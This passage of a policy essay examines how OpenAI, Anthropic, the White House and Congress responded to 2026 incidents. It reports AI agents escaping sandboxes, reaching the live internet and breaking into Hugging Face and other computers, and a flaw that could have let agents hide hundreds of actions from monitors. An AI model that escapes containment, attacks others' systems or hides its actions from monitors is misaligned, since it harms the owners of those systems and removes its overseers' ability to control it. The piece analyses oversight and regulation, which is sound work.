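These changes were only partly a response to failure. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. But OpenAI was clearly responding to the attack when, immediately afterward, it stopped running its most advanced models in research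 systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI's September pause was caused solely by a research model's escape from its sandbox on 20 September. OpenAI halted training and internal use of its most capable models and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

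Both pauses have ended, but some of the changes made during them have lasted. These changes mostly limit what a model can access and do little to change what it tries to do. OpenAI says it now also applies its alignment training at more stages and puts more effort into rewarding honesty and discouraging cheating, but nobody outside the company has measured the effect.

Outside checks have been limited in other ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. OpenAI also did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three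 weeks after it restarted, so outsiders could not object beforehand.

The most lasting reform may be procedural. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would form a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and had not finished the framework. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

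This change goes beyond repairing one model because it applies to every model OpenAI develops. OpenAI alone writes the safety case, judges it and can rewrite the rules. In its post, the company says only that its internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, under the oversight of a committee of its foundation's board.

### Anthropic's pause and the pledge it had dropped

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after the break-ins it disclosed in July and the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5. Nolan reports that Anthropic built a system to block any action that looked like an attempt to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. But Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before it discovered the break-ins in July, so they cannot have been the reason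 for that move.

Anthropic's written policy had moved in the opposite direction five months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Three years of public chatbot failures and repairs had not created enough pressure for the company to keep it.

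Anthropic then paused anyway, which suggests that a company can act responsibly without a written pledge, at least when its own models have just broken into other people's computers. But a pledge would have told outsiders in advance what would trigger a pause and what conditions would end it. Without one, Anthropic chose the scope and length itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

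### Calls to slow down together

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta raised this problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of advanced AI if necessary. Nolan attributes the letter to the wave of incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

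Amodei went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Others disagreed with the whole idea. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of human extinction "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, thought companies should manage the risks themselves. Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News.

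The government's main response was a voluntary accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

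The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account.

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

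The controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", so they are clearly linked to the summer's break-ins. But the companies set their own standards and choose their own auditors, and the White House has announced no penalty for missing a date.

### Laws passed before the failures and bills written after them

Lawmakers had passed the main binding rules before July 2026. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers took effect two weeks after OpenAI's admission, on a date legislators had set two years earlier.

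California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop* describes it as the first AI safety law in the United States. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law was a response to a particular failure.

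Chatbot harms led directly to one law, California's SB 243, passed in October 2025. It requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are not talking to a person. Megan Garcia, whose son's death led to the lawsuit against Character.AI, had campaigned for it. This is a small-scale example of the corrective feedback loops Carlsmith describes, because a failure in one company's product led to rules for every company selling something similar in the state.

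Agents' failures have so far led to bills in Congress but no federal statute. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

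The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which gave the bill its publicity. It would cover only incidents that happened outside structured testing and only systems that their owners offered to others. The attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it. The two-day interval and the bill's poor fit with the attack both suggest that Lieu and Moran had drafted much of it beforehand.

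Other proposals have become stricter since the summer. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft from June, before the Hugging Face attack, originally barred states from adding certain obligations. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since reworked it to leave stronger state laws in place and to require disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

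*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | How the government would learn of a danger | Particular feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations check models | No binding federal safety standards |
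| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check models | Developers need a licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The draft SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, so it could cover an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The government's power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, longer than the 15 months OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2.

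The November 2026 elections made the bills more likely to pass but did not guarantee it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. Members of both parties have formed a House caucus that intends to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on them. Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose such incidents.

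Trump could still veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a united Democratic party would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he favours "self-policing" by the industry. But his administration may be less opposed to control than he sounds. Hashim and colleagues say that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to new models.

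### Competition, cost and the number of actors

Carlsmith doubted that warnings would be enough because developers compete, caution costs money and many parties have to act. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused, although they were competing and both preparing to sell shares to the public. Both had just suffered similar failures and paused at about the same time, so each lost less ground by pausing. Their restraint was also brief. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it advertised a better result than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

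OpenAI reports that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A company with a fixed supply of chips would therefore get about 17% less work from those models. OpenAI has so far accepted this substantial loss, but a competitor could avoid it by monitoring less, which is why Adler and the employees who signed the letter want rules that apply to everyone.

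The obstacle the response has addressed least is the number of actors. The accord covers five American developers and a chipmaker. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI, the Chinese companies whose open-weight models trail the leaders by months, have not signed it. Opponents of a slowdown argue that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. A two-week pause hardly affects that race, but one long enough to solve a difficult alignment problem might use up the whole American lead.

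### Speed and permanence

The response was quick by the standards of other industries. Ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, six companies had signed an accord with the president. The FAA set up its reporting system more than a year after the crash near Washington that prompted it, and NASA flew the shuttle for years with a joint it knew to be faulty. Unlike those accidents, the agents' break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and its main harms were copied data and weeks of repairs. Companies still stopped profitable work, and members of Congress wrote bills that could halt an entire product. People responded before the failures became severe, as Carlsmith's hope requires.

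The comparison is too generous to the AI industry in one respect. The FAA created a system that every airline could use and that still exists. The accord is a promise to set up controls, and nobody yet knows whether the auditors will find anything or whether a company would obey them if they did. Anthropic's dropped pledge shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment before the situation it was meant for arises. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

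| Change | Did a failure prompt it? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks a launch over behaviour | Yes, GPT-4o and probably Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI trains without internet access | Yes, Hugging Face and the September escape | OpenAI |
| Anthropic moves engineers to security | No, it began before the break-ins came to light | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Largely | Any company that signed it |
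| EU AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Legislators |
| SB 243 on companion chatbots | Yes, suicides of young users | Legislators |
| Federal bills | Partly; some drafts came earlier | Not yet law |

Wider feedback loops have therefore formed, but mainly inside the companies that had the failures. Those companies can undo the reforms they made after the agents' break-ins, and most of the binding laws on advanced models did not result from the failures. The exception is SB 243, which addresses a harm that grieving families campaigned against. No similar group campaigns against break-ins at software companies, so pressure for a federal law may fade if several months pass without a known incident, whether because models have become safer or because nobody has found the incidents.
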